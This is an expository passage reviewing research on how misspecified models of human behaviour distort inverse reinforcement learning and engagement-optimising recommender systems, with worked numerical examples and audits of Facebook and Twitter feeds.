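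The table follows from a general rule. Suppose a model predicts different behaviour for any two reward functions that aren't equivalent. Then an error in the model is harmless only if the person behaves as the model predicts for someone with equivalent values. The 2024 paper extends this rule to nearly equivalent values. A wrong temperature is harmless because it has the same effect as multiplying every value by a positive constant, which doesn't change any ranking.

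All three models fail if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong environment dynamics (the probabilities that each action will lead to each outcome).

### A discount factor that is wrong by one hundredth

Suppose a customer can either borrow 990 today and repay 1,000 next month, or accept a gift of 5. The customer cares only about money and discounts it by a factor of 0.98 a month. The loan is worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 to them, so they usually borrow. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 values the loan at 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. It would predict that the customer takes the gift, so it may infer from the borrowing that they enjoy being in debt.

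A smaller error in the discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because a larger loan brings it back. If the true factor is 0.989, borrowing 9,900 and repaying 10,000 is again worth 10 to the customer and 0 according to the learner.

Skalse and Abate use a similar example with three states. They increase the reward for one step and reduce the reward for the next, so the two changes cancel at the assumed discount factor. This kind of change is called potential shaping. A model with that discount factor predicts the same behaviour before and after the change. At any other discount factor the changes don't cancel, and if they are large enough, they reverse the person's preference. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in every environment where actions affect what happens next. It affects all three standard models, and they expect it to affect any other model with exponential discounting.

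Mistakes about the dynamics can similarly lead a learner to infer the wrong values. In another of their examples, a person moves around a grid with a slippery floor. Stepping right takes them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The person dislikes moving straight right (−1) but enjoys both diagonals (+2 each). On average, stepping right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1, so they do it. A learner that assumes every step goes exactly where the person intends will infer that they like moving straight right, when they dislike it.

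### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

The 2023 paper treats reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it counts even a tiny error as a failure. Skalse and Abate suspected at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct preferences. Checking this in the 2024 paper required a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

They argue that the squared distance used by Hong and Bhatia is unsuitable. Multiplying every value by 100 changes no preference, but it can produce an enormous squared distance. Valuing something at 0.001 and valuing it at −0.001 are opposite preferences, yet they are almost the same point. Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance instead, which takes three steps to calculate:

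1. Remove everything from the two reward functions that can't affect how they rank policies, such as changes that cancel at the correct discount factor.
2. Scale what remains of each function to a length of 1.
3. Take half the distance between the results.

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It is small exactly when the worst possible loss from acting on the wrong reward function is small relative to the difference in expected reward between the best and worst policies.

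By this measure, Skalse and Abate's earlier suspicion was wrong. If the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, a learner using one of the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. A learner that ignored the data and assumed the person cared about nothing would have an equally good guarantee, because complete indifference is at a distance of 0.5 from any real set of preferences.

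Another theorem shows that if a human model is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in values produces only a tiny change in predicted behaviour, then an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can lead the AI to infer almost exactly the opposite values. The noisy-rational and maximal causal entropy models are both continuous.

The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent. Suppose one guest values two snacks at 10 and 10.001, and another values them at 10.001 and 10. At a temperature of 1, the first guest picks the first snack 49.975% of the time and the second guest 50.025%, so a host could easily confuse them. But neither guest would lose much if the host served the wrong snack. The second step of the STARC calculation hides this by scaling up trivial preferences until they look as important as any others. The result about discount factors is more worrying because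 it doesn't depend on near-indifference.

All these results describe the worst case, so a single reward function that misleads the learner breaks the guarantee, however unlikely that function is. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance can restore the guarantee. For example, if a person can value only one event, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, so a mistake about it does no harm.

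This explains much of the disagreement with Hong and Bhatia. The learner in their gridworlds was given the whole reward function except the value of the goal, so it couldn't explain a surprising choice by inferring a preference for debt. Their theory also assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that Hong and Bhatia leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

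A short list of possible reward functions is reasonable for a landing pad, but much harder to justify for what somebody wants from their career. A neural network can represent a very long list of reward functions, so the pessimistic theorems are probably more relevant to engineers who use one as the reward function.

### Recent results on people who don't fit the model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the maximal causal entropy model can exactly reproduce the behaviour of anyone who takes every action at least occasionally. A good fit therefore proves little, because the learner can always get one by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it.

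The guest in the earlier example wants to stop eating chips but takes one on nine of ten occasions. The formula gives taking a chip a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.11 and leaving it a reward of ln 0.1 = −2.30, so taking one appears better by 2.2. A learner with a poor forecast, which predicts that the guest takes a chip 60% of the time, infers an advantage of only 0.4. If taking a chip is worse by 1 according to the guest's real values, the learner's error grows from 1.4 to 3.2 as its forecast improves from 60% to 90%.

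The paper's method selects one of the many reward functions that fit, for instance by fixing the reward for doing nothing. Its error bounds tighten as the learner's estimate of the person's behaviour improves. But these bounds measure the distance to the reward the model implies, which the paper acknowledges may differ from the person's actual reward if the person doesn't behave as the model assumes.

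Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much error remains after any number of demonstrations. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the inferred reward will also work elsewhere. For an expert who doesn't quite fit the model, they prove that, up to constant factors,

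loss from acting on the inferred reward ≤ (a term that shrinks with more demonstrations) + (the expert's own loss)

The expert's own loss is how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible by their true reward function, and more demonstrations never remove it. If the learner is wrong only about how random the expert is, the upper limit on this loss grows with the square of the relative error, so halving the error cuts the limit to a quarter.

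This is reassuring, because the learner ends up doing about as well as the expert. However, the proof assumes that the expert behaves exactly as the model would expect of somebody with a nearby reward function, an assumption close to Skalse and Abate's rule for tolerable errors. The two reward functions must also be very close. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments, where each demonstration lasts 100 steps, they can differ by only about five millionths, when the whole reward function has a length of at most 1.

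Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study people who are still finding out what they like. In their example, an observer watches a friend play several slot machines without seeing the winnings, and tries to infer how good the friend currently thinks each machine is. This is easier than inferring what the machines really pay. Their bound on the error has two parts, which depend on how far the friend's choice probabilities differ from those of the assumed strategy, and how far the friend's beliefs differ from those the strategy would form from the same results. Watching for longer doesn't reduce the second part.

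In simulations with four machines, Petriconi and colleagues tested an observer that used the wrong formula to infer the friend's beliefs from the friend's choices. The error averaged over all rounds fell with time, mainly because the friend settled on one machine and those rounds counted as having no error. Over the rounds that revealed something about the friend's beliefs, the error levelled off above zero. Once the friend nearly always plays the same machine, an observer can predict the next play almost perfectly but learns almost nothing from it, because many different beliefs about the other machines fit the same behaviour.

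## A well-meaning platform whose users act against their own wishes

The theorems on misspecified human models concern learners that try to recover a reward function. Many online platforms skip that step. They predict what will keep people watching or scrolling and show them more of it. They assume that engagement means satisfaction, which is a form of revealed preference, the economists' assumption that people's choices show what they prefer.

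Kleinberg and colleagues' paper with the party host and the potato chips uses a mathematical model to examine this assumption. The well-meaning platform in the model has detailed data on how long its users stay, but little or none on how much they benefit.

### Two systems and one feed

A user in the model goes through a feed one item at a time. The user's impulsive side, system 1, reacts only to the current item. The reflective side, system 2, considers the whole visit, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities matter:

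- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more. After that, items are worth nothing to it.
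- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A visit has two phases. System 2 wants a first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Each of them leaves the user better off by v − W. Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. Before that happens, the user consumes an average of p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) more items, and each one wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives the formulas in the paper:

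expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform, and stays away if the expected net utility is negative. The results below use v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

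The user wants five items on average in every row. At the limit of p = 5/6, the wasted time, p/(1 − p), cancels the gain of 5 from the first phase. The paper's general expression for this limit, 1 − W/((v − W)/(1 − q) + W), also gives 5/6.

If the platform gradually made its content more moreish, it would see sessions grow from 5 items to 10, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero net utility.

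### When engagement and utility rise together

A platform can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses observable features, such as a video's topic or length, and each choice comes with some combination of the three hidden quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations that the available content can produce. They compare manifolds to kinds of food, because getting people to eat more is good for them if the food is salad but not if it is candy.

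The effect can also reverse along a single manifold. Suppose more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so v = 2 + p, while q and W stay at 0.8 and 1. As p rises from 0 to about 0.55, sessions grow from 5 items to 6.2 and net utility rises from 5 to 6.5. Beyond that, sessions keep growing but utility falls, reaching zero at p = 0.905, where the user consumes 14.5 items.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best content for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while being worth less per item. The second case can happen without any temptation. Suppose p = 0 and W = 1, and somebody wants to learn how to fix a tap. A rambling series of videos with q = 0.9 and v = 1.2 keeps them for ten videos and has a net utility of 2. A concise series with q = 0.5 and v = 3 keeps them for two videos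 and has a net utility of 4.

Maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05 and every item is worth 2, the paper's bound on the user's loss is 0.05 × 2 / 0.95, or about 0.11.

### What a better forecast does

A platform that maximises engagement has to predict from an item's features how long people will stay. Suppose one feed, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, keeps users for 6 items and gives them a net utility of 4, while another keeps them for 9 items. The second feed's content could be more moreish, with p raised to 0.8, which would lower net utility to 1. It could instead hold system 2's interest for longer, with q raised to 0.875, which would increase net utility to 7. In both cases, the platform picks the second feed if it expects that feed to keep users longer.

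| How often the platform identifies the longer feed | Average items per session | Average utility if that feed is more moreish | Average utility if that feed holds real interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 9 | 1 | 7 |

If the longer feed is more moreish, every improvement in the forecast makes the user worse off. The platform still makes the same link assumption, but it is now better at finding the content for which that assumption is wrong. If the longer feed is of real interest to the user, the same improvement helps them. Average session length is identical in the two cases, so the platform can't use it to tell them apart. A real catalogue contains both kinds of content, and the result depends on which kind dominates among the items with the highest forecasts.

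Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more alike from person to person than considered judgements, which makes them easier to predict, especially when people face too much information. A model trained to predict behaviour would then learn what triggers system 1 more easily than what satisfies system 2. This is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and doesn't test it.

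Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) examine the value of the platform's knowledge more directly. In their model, a user slowly learns how good a product is, but "glossiness", meaning features that make the product look better than it is, distorts the user's judgement. AI lets the platform learn which products are glossy. The user benefits from this if glossiness wears off quickly, but loses if it lasts. According to an earlier version, *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023), the loss occurs because the platform uses its superior information to steer people towards glossy products. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues' platform, this one exploits its users' mistakes, so it illustrates how a less well-meaning platform could use the same knowledge to harm users.

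### Behaviour that reveals more than session length

More data on session lengths would not solve the well-meaning platform's problem, because swapping p and q leaves the full distribution of session lengths unchanged. Suppose v = 4 and W = 1. A feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has a net utility of 14, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 has a net utility of 2. Sessions average 6 items on both feeds, and a platform could predict the distribution of their lengths perfectly without knowing whether its users' net utility was 14 or 2.

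The platform could tell the two feeds apart by counting visitors. People vary in what else they could be doing, and by the formula for net utility, the first feed is worth visiting only for people whose W is below 3.33, and the second only for those whose W is below 1.33. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how many people use the platform as well as how long they stay. Revealed preference still works for the decision to visit, because system 2 makes that decision.

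However, this depends on people predicting correctly how a visit will go. Somebody who expects to watch five videos and always watches nine may keep coming back, like the naive gym member who keeps paying. Links and embedded videos can also draw people in before system 2 has decided.

Surveys are another source of evidence, but platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out what kind of content manifold the platform has. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with p = 0.8, their average answer would be five items, compared with the nine they consumed.

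Break reminders can test whether content is very moreish and help users if it is. In the model, a break is like an item that is worth little, doesn't tempt system 1 and doesn't satisfy system 2's interest, such as one with p = 0, q = 1 and v = 0. Suppose a feed's items have p = 0.8, q = 0.8 and v = 2. Replacing a tenth of them with these breaks raises net utility from 1 to 1.9. If the items' p is only 0.1, the same breaks lower net utility from 4.9 to 4.3, since they mostly interrupt people who want to continue. When many users leave immediately after a break, the content is probably very moreish.

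Users could also try to correct the platform. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favourite singer. System 2 decides whether to start listening, and system 1 decides for how long. If they listen to ten songs when offered the singer but only four when offered calm music, an algorithm that maximises listening will recommend calm music only if they refuse the singer more than 60% of the time. Refusing means giving up music they partly enjoy in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. Giving users a way to signal disapproval that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, considerably reduces how far ahead they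 must look.

### When creators respond to the ranking

Kleinberg and colleagues take the available content as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who compete for recommendations. Creators can invest in quality, which users like, or in cheaper tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both increase engagement. In one version of the model,

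engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = baseline + quality − tricks / tolerance

The baseline is the value of content made without effort, and tolerance measures how little the user minds tricks. The user accepts an item if its utility is at least zero. The platform knows how engaging each item is and recommends the most engaging one the user would accept.

Suppose tricks take no effort, and the baseline and tolerance are both 1. A creator whose video has a quality of 0.5 can add tricks up to a level of 1.5, where the user's utility is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Adding fewer tricks would make it easier for a rival to win the recommendation. Every creator reasons this way, so the user's utility is 0 however good the videos are. If the platform instead chose at random among acceptable items, neither quality nor tricks would improve a creator's chances. Creators would make no effort, and the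 user would get the baseline of 1.

Perfect knowledge of engagement is therefore worse for the user than no forecast. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens whenever all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is positive. If the baseline is zero or negative, users get nothing under either method. With two kinds of user, either method can be better. The random choice used in the theorem is also fairly favourable to users, since the platform still screens out anything they would reject.

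Making tricks require more effort doesn't necessarily help. When all users have the same tolerance for tricks, it lowers the average quality of what they consume, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues show that these results also apply to Kleinberg and colleagues' model if moreishness counts as the trick and the span of system 2's interest counts as quality.

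### Engagement can mislead even without temptation

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) assume that users always choose the option that is best for them. On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a very high value for a few fans and −1 for everyone else, averaging zero across users. If one user in a hundred is a fan, that user values niche items at 99. Mood randomly changes the value of every option, so choices follow the noisy-rational formula, although the randomness here doesn't represent mistakes.

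If fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always recommending two popular items. Users then choose one of them 84% of the time, and the average utility of a visit is 1.86. Showing niche items to a fan would raise the fan's engagement from 84% to nearly 100%, and their utility from 1.86 to about 99. Engagement barely reflects this gain in utility because every choice counts equally, whatever the item is worth to the user.

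Besbes and colleagues propose showing one popular and one niche item until the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. When fans are very rare and the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, this raises average utility by 53.4% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%. Fans receive all of the gain in utility, and everyone else loses slightly while the platform learns what they like. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that rarer fans have proportionally stronger tastes.

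More accurate prediction would help these users. A platform that could identify the fans would show them niche items, which would raise both engagement and utility. But a platform that optimizes only for engagement has little reason to identify them.

### Why recommending only worthy items fails

People may not follow a platform's recommendations even when it recommends what is best for them rather than what maximises engagement. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) illustrate this in *Recommendation and Temptation* with an anecdote. One of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs, and ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* first. That person returned the disc unwatched four months later, and eventually saw the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

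Their model gives each item two properties. Enrichment is its real value to the user, and temptation is its immediate appeal. The user compares the recommended items with whatever else is available at the time and picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the user puts on enrichment when choosing. The platform's aim is to maximise the enrichment people actually get, on or off the platform. If it recommends a single item, this is

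P(user picks the item) × its enrichment + P(user does something else) × average enrichment of the alternative

Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the item with the highest value of this expression in every round is the best possible strategy if the platform knows everything except which alternative the user will have.

An example with invented numbers shows why the probabilities matter. Suppose λ = 0.25, and the alternative's choice score is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 7. The last two columns give the expected enrichment when the alternative is gambling, worth 0, and when it is revising for an exam, worth 8.

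| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Chance of being picked | Instead of gambling | Instead of revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 10% | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 10 | 7.75 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The popular science show is the best choice for the gambler. The documentary is no better for them than cat videos, because it usually fails to keep them from gambling. For the student, the documentary is best, mainly because it is unlikely to interrupt their revision. Offering more items can do harm, since a gambler who sees cat videos next to the popular science show will pick the cat videos.

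The platform needs to predict people's choices accurately to help them. If it wrongly believed that the gambler would pick the documentary 80% of the time, it would recommend the documentary expecting an enrichment of 8, but achieve only 1. Whether the predictions help or harm people depends on the link assumption. The paper's click-based recommender uses the same choice scores as the platform but recommends the items with the highest scores, so it would show cat videos to both people.

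Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, extend the student's case by allowing the recommender to recommend nothing. They consider trips to places such as restaurants, where people can't recover the time and money they spend on travel. One of their rules allows a recommendation only if the trip is likely enough to be worth the time and money it takes. Another allows it only if the trip is expected to be nearly as good as the person's best alternative. Both rules require an estimate of what the person values, so a recommender that learned those values only from past trips would still need a sound link assumption.

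Anwar and colleagues propose getting this estimate by comparing people's choices with their ratings. They assume people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. The platform also has to learn, perhaps from short surveys, how enriching people's alternatives are on average.

The first test of the method used 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. The method produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate users' preferences from past data. When the platform's items were generally more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks was also better than recommending by enrichment, because it kept people on the platform.

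The other test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw recommended and which they passed over, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed this from the times of the ratings. They treated 25 ratings from each sampled user as choices, generated the recommendations a ratings-based system would have made before each one, and used films outside their sample as alternatives. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect only enrichment. They then fitted their model to these data and simulated 50 further choices per user. Their method again outperformed recommending by ratings or clicks.

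The simulation result is weak evidence about real viewers, because the simulation treated the fitted model as the truth and gave the method full knowledge of it. The theorem proves that the method is best under almost exactly these conditions. The method would have performed best in the simulation even if real people chose films in an entirely different way.

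## Evidence from Facebook and Twitter

To test whether real platforms fail as the models predict, researchers need a measure of what users want that is separate from what users do. Platforms rarely publish one, so some researchers have audited feeds from outside, recording what an algorithm shows people and asking them about it. Others have run randomised trials with the companies.

The Facebook and Twitter audits compared systems that differed in which behaviour they predicted or in how they turned predictions into a ranking. These comparisons test whether engagement is a good guide to preferences. The thesis is about how accurately a system predicts behaviour, and the audits don't test whether predicting engagement more accurately makes matters worse.

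### Predicting one thing and hoping for another

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a submarine commander who can't see the surrounding water but can time the echoes of a sound. The sonar converts those times into distances using the speed of sound, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. A commander who could predict every echo time but knew no physics couldn't tell where anything was.

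Inferring people's preferences from their clicks is what Kleinberg and colleagues call an inversion problem. It requires a theory of why people click, and collecting more clicks doesn't provide one. This differs from having several goals, because a route planner that balances speed against fuel use can measure both, whereas a platform's logs record clicks but not satisfaction.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write the usual link assumption as a formula. If D is what a person chooses and D* is what they would choose after careful thought with all the available information, their error is

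ε = D − D*

Recommender systems implicitly rely on ε averaging zero among similar people facing similar options. This assumption fits scattered slips, like the chess players' blunders, but not shared habits.

There is some evidence that the average isn't zero. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being, and afterwards used Facebook 22% less.

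Engineers have solved at least one inversion problem. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better answers are lower down. Eye-tracking studies measured this habit, and search engines now correct for it.

### The Facebook audit

The main real-world example in *The Inversion Problem* comes from *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). Agan and colleagues start from psychological research showing that people favour their own group more when they act automatically (quickly and with little thought). An algorithm that learns from automatic behaviour should therefore pick up more of this favouritism than one that learns from deliberate behaviour.

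Facebook's News Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, while its People You May Know algorithm suggests new friends, whom people consider more carefully. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more over adding a friend than over reacting to a post.

For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens on a video call. Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed, and the users rated posts from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that users equally wanted to see, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where Agan and colleagues compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the difference was 1.11 places.

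Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as News Feed "hiding" posts by friends from another group, which is a strong word for a difference of about one place in 60. But users' preferences also had little effect on the ranking. In the American data, posts by friends of the user's own race in the lowest quarter of users' ratings ranked about as high as posts by friends of other races in the second-lowest quarter.

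The users' own ratings showed almost no favouritism. Agan and colleagues also asked 104 of the Americans about the posts they had most recently reacted to or commented on.

| Group of ten posts | Share by friends of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Most wanted, by the user's ratings | 44.7% |
| First in News Feed | 50.5% |
| Most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

The feed falls between what people wanted and what they did. If News Feed had predicted these reactions more accurately and ranked posts by them, it might have moved further from what people wanted. The audit can't confirm this, because reactions are only part of what the algorithm predicts, and people can react only to posts they have seen.

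Interviewers recorded the first 60 People You May Know suggestions shown to 436 of the Americans, which showed no detectable favouritism. The data rule out an own-race advantage of more than 0.19 places. The Indian result also showed no clear favouritism, but was too imprecise to exclude an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in more than the behaviour they learn from. The measures of preference also differed. For suggested friends, users rated how familiar each person was rather than how much they wanted to connect. If people know more members of their own group, adjusting for familiarity could hide some favouritism.

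### Rushed choices and what the algorithm learns from them

A laboratory experiment isolated the effect of haste. Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations, and randomly attached names that suggested the recommender's race and gender. They told some participants that they had only five minutes, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock.

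Unrushed participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on each set of choices and had both rank films for the same new users. The algorithm trained on unrushed choices ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher, and the one trained on rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

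A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Favouritism was 0.8 points when participants were not rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The algorithms trained on these choices still favoured the participants' own group, by 1.9 and 3.3 places.

Weak favouritism in choices can become strong favouritism in a ranking because an algorithm has little information about each item. Its forecasts for different items are then close together, so a small group effect can change their order. An example with figures like those in Agan and colleagues' simulation shows what happens as the forecast improves. Suppose a post's click rate is 0.01 higher when its author belongs to the user's own group. Features available to the algorithm make the rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and features unavailable to it make the rate vary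 with a standard deviation of 0.05. None of these features is related to group.

| What the algorithm predicts from | How often an own-group post outranks another group's post |
|---|---|
| Visible features | 50% |
| Visible features and the author's group | 76% |
| Everything that affects clicks | 56% |

Each row predicts clicks better than the row above, but whether this improves the ranking depends on what the algorithm learns next. If users don't really care about the author's group, the right figure is 50%. Learning the author's group makes the ranking worse. Learning the remaining features then reverses most of that effect, because the order depends more on differences between the posts themselves.

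Agan and colleagues suggest two remedies. A platform could survey a small sample of users to find out which kinds of post get more clicks than people's preferences justify, then correct the ranking for everyone. It could also compare quick behaviour with slower behaviour. Suppose own-group posts have an advantage of 6 percentage points in quick taps and 4 points in comments. Those 4 points might be a real preference, or might disappear if people thought for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the platform can't tell which from data that contains no behaviour slower than commenting, so it again needs a theory.

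Facebook has tried giving more weight to slower behaviour. In January 2018 it announced that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", like conversations between friends and relatives, and comments began to count for more. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which employees warned that the weighting rewarded outrage. The change altered how much each behaviour counted in the ranking, so it isn't evidence about the accuracy of behaviour models. But it does suggest that effort is an imperfect sign of preference, since someone can spend ten minutes on a furious reply to a post they wish they had never seen.

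### Twitter's algorithm against a chronological feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At the time, the platform ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet. Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

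Users then judged both sets of tweets, usually mixed in random order. Milli and colleagues randomized only the order and did not have users spend weeks with either feed, so the audit measures immediate reactions. The two feeds differed in their ranking rule, and the researchers did not vary the accuracy of Twitter's predictions.

The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations.

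| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies from the other side | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| User wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than a random chronological tweet about 63% of the time. For a difference of 0.06, the figure would be 52%, which is close to chance.

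Some of the results favour the algorithm. Users slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall, and reading them made people happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. But users liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to users' preferences for the feed as a whole and a misleading one for political tweets. Tracking only average satisfaction would not have revealed the problem with political tweets.

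*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also compared users' timelines with the accounts they had chosen to follow, and found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets. Whether this has lasting effects is less clear. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms that found no significant effect on users' feelings about the opposing political side over periods of up to three months.

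### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each user had judged and kept the ten the user most wanted to see. This again changed the ranking rule. The tweets in this feed were happier than those in the engagement feed and contained less anger and political hostility.

However, hostility fell mainly because the new feed left out tweets attacking the user's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common, and users saw fewer tweets by political opponents. On Facebook, by contrast, following users' ratings would have shown them more posts from other racial or religious groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that users' political favouritism may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people what they want won't remove it. When the researchers ranked less hostile tweets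 higher among those users wanted equally, hostility fell sharply without narrowing the feed to the user's own side.

The choice of tweets may have affected these results, because the algorithm had already picked about half of the tweets for engagement. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to curate news feeds themselves. Their feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did, but contained a similar amount of news from across the political divide. Participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference.

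Recent experiments have tried to learn more about what people want before ranking posts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved of 56% of posts and disapproved of 22% in feeds built from an interview about their preferences, compared with 50% and 28% in a baseline feed. The interview also seems to have made people harder to please, since those interviewed rated every feed lower. Morewedge and colleagues warn against relying on stated preferences alone, because people often can't explain why they like what they like.

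Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that occasionally asks users, within the feed, whether they want more videos like the one they are watching. If it finds too few videos on a topic the user wants, it searches for some, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's algorithm still treats viewing as a sign of preference, but some of that viewing is now based on what the user has said they want. The extension also inserts and removes videos directly, so it changes both the behaviour the algorithm learns from and the final ranking.

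In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they managed their own settings. Videos on topics users had requested made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% without it. Compass users also felt more in control. They gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those ratings are a more independent test than the share of requested topics, which Compass was designed to increase, but fifteen people are too few to establish whether Compass improves them.

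Large platforms already use stated preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts on seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and include those predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay.

### Trials in which the recommender learned more

To test the thesis directly, researchers would use the same ranking rule for two groups and predict the same behaviour for both, but make the predictions less accurate for one group, for example by withholding personal data. They would then ask both groups what they valued. Ludwig and colleagues suggest also giving a random sample of users more information to see whether they change their choices. None of the studies described here does all of this, but a few trials come closer than the audits.

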